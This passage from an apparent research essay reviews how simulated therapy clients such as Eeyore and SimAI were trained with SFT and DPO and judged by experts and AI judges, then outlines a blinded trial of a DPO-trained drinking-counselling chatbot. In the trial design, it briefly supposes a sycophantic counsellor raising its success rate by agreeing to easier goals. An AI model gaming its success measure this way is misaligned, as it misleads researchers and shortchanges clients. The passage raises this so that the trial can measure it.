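To fix this, they trained the client with SFT and DPO. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,042 human conversations related to depression, each with a profile of the client's symptoms and circumstances. The first round of DPO used 1,933 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. To make the rejected replies, they altered 30% of the details in a profile, for example by turning a severe symptom into a mild one, and had the model answer using the altered profile.

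For the second round, ten mental health professionals chatted with the model and compared two replies at each turn, judging which seemed more like a real depressed person with that profile. They made 317 judgements and preferred one reply in 82% of them. Liu and colleagues used 250 of the judgements for training. Training on these labels favours replies that seem realistic, not replies that show good counselling or change someone's mind.

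Fifteen other experts then compared Eeyore with two simulated clients built by prompting GPT-4o. Eeyore had the highest average on all five scales, though some differences were not statistically significant. It led by the most in avoiding AI-like answers and expressing emotion subtly. Liu and colleagues did not test the model without its DPO stages, so SFT on human conversations could account for most of the improvement.

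An automated interviewer scored the three clients almost the same. On severity of symptoms, for example, they received 4.29, 4.22 and 4.28 out of 5. *PatientAct* (2026) also found that an AI judge ranked simulated clients differently from human raters. AI judges may therefore fail to detect when a simulated client is unrealistic, and most of the counselling studies relied on such judges.

### Does a realistic client respond like a real one?

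Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, tried to model what drives a client's behaviour. Their simulator starts from a map of how a client's thoughts, feelings and actions affect one another. For example, anxiety may lead to avoidance, which leads to isolation. After SFT, they used DPO to favour conversations from which another model could reconstruct the map.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three other simulated clients, including Eeyore, for 15 minutes each. SimAI received the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and for resembling a real client (4.47). One evaluator praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure." But it scored 3.63 for how much it challenged the counsellor, while the highest-rated of the other clients scored 3.90.

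Li and colleagues also found that Eeyore repeated itself heavily when given only a short profile. A counsellor training with it might practise on much the same client every time.

They acknowledge that high ratings don't show that the simulator works as real patients do, and warn against training AI systems on a simulator's quirks. A professional can tell whether "Not sure" sounds like a depressed client, but not whether that client would drink less after one reply than after another. To test whether a simulated client responds as a real one does, researchers could give it the counsellor's replies from recorded sessions and see whether the replies that drew change talk from the real client also draw it from the simulated one. Passing this test would show only that the simulator talks like a client, because a simulated client has no actual drinking that researchers could measure.

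### A trial of the second stage

A decisive trial would start with one SFT model and train a copy of it further with DPO. It would randomly assign clients to the SFT model, the DPO model, or the SFT model with the best available prompt. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a good prompt helps real clients as much as DPO does.

Neither the clients nor the staff who measure the results should know which version each client has. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a double-blind trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, in which 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used a rules-based version. The trial lasted two weeks with no follow-up, which is too short to show a lasting change in drinking.

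The clients would be people who had asked for help with their drinking and set their own goals, such as no beer on weeknights, or deciding within a month whether to cut down. Researchers should record each goal before the first conversation, because a sycophantic counsellor could otherwise raise its success rate by agreeing to a less ambitious one. They should also ask everyone how much they are drinking at six and twelve months, and check the answers with blood tests.

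The trial would have to be large. Access to the app in Angelucci and colleagues' trial had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and one extra training stage would probably add less. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 390 people per group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570. Researchers would need to recruit more people than that to allow for missing data, since only 218 of Ash's 305 users provided symptom scores at six weeks.

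Three other outcomes need their own measures:

- **Autonomy:** Clients would say whether they felt pressured and whether the goal still felt like their own. Trained raters would count acts of persuasion and confrontation in the transcripts.
- **Accuracy:** Fact-checkers would count false claims in each conversation, including claims about what the client had said earlier.
- **Dependence:** Researchers would withdraw the chatbot after three months, then record whether clients struggled without it, kept their gains and sought help from other people.

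Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because heavy use could mean that a client is working hard or can't manage alone. Jacobson told Hepburn that some attachment is necessary for therapy to work, and Hull and colleagues found that, among users who improved, heavier use of Ash tended to go with greater improvement. Withdrawing the chatbot would help to distinguish hard work from dependence.

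Staff would need to monitor all three groups in the same way and record every intervention in each. If they corrected dangerous replies from the DPO model twice as often, its clients might do just as well as the others, and the corrections would be the only sign that the model was less safe.
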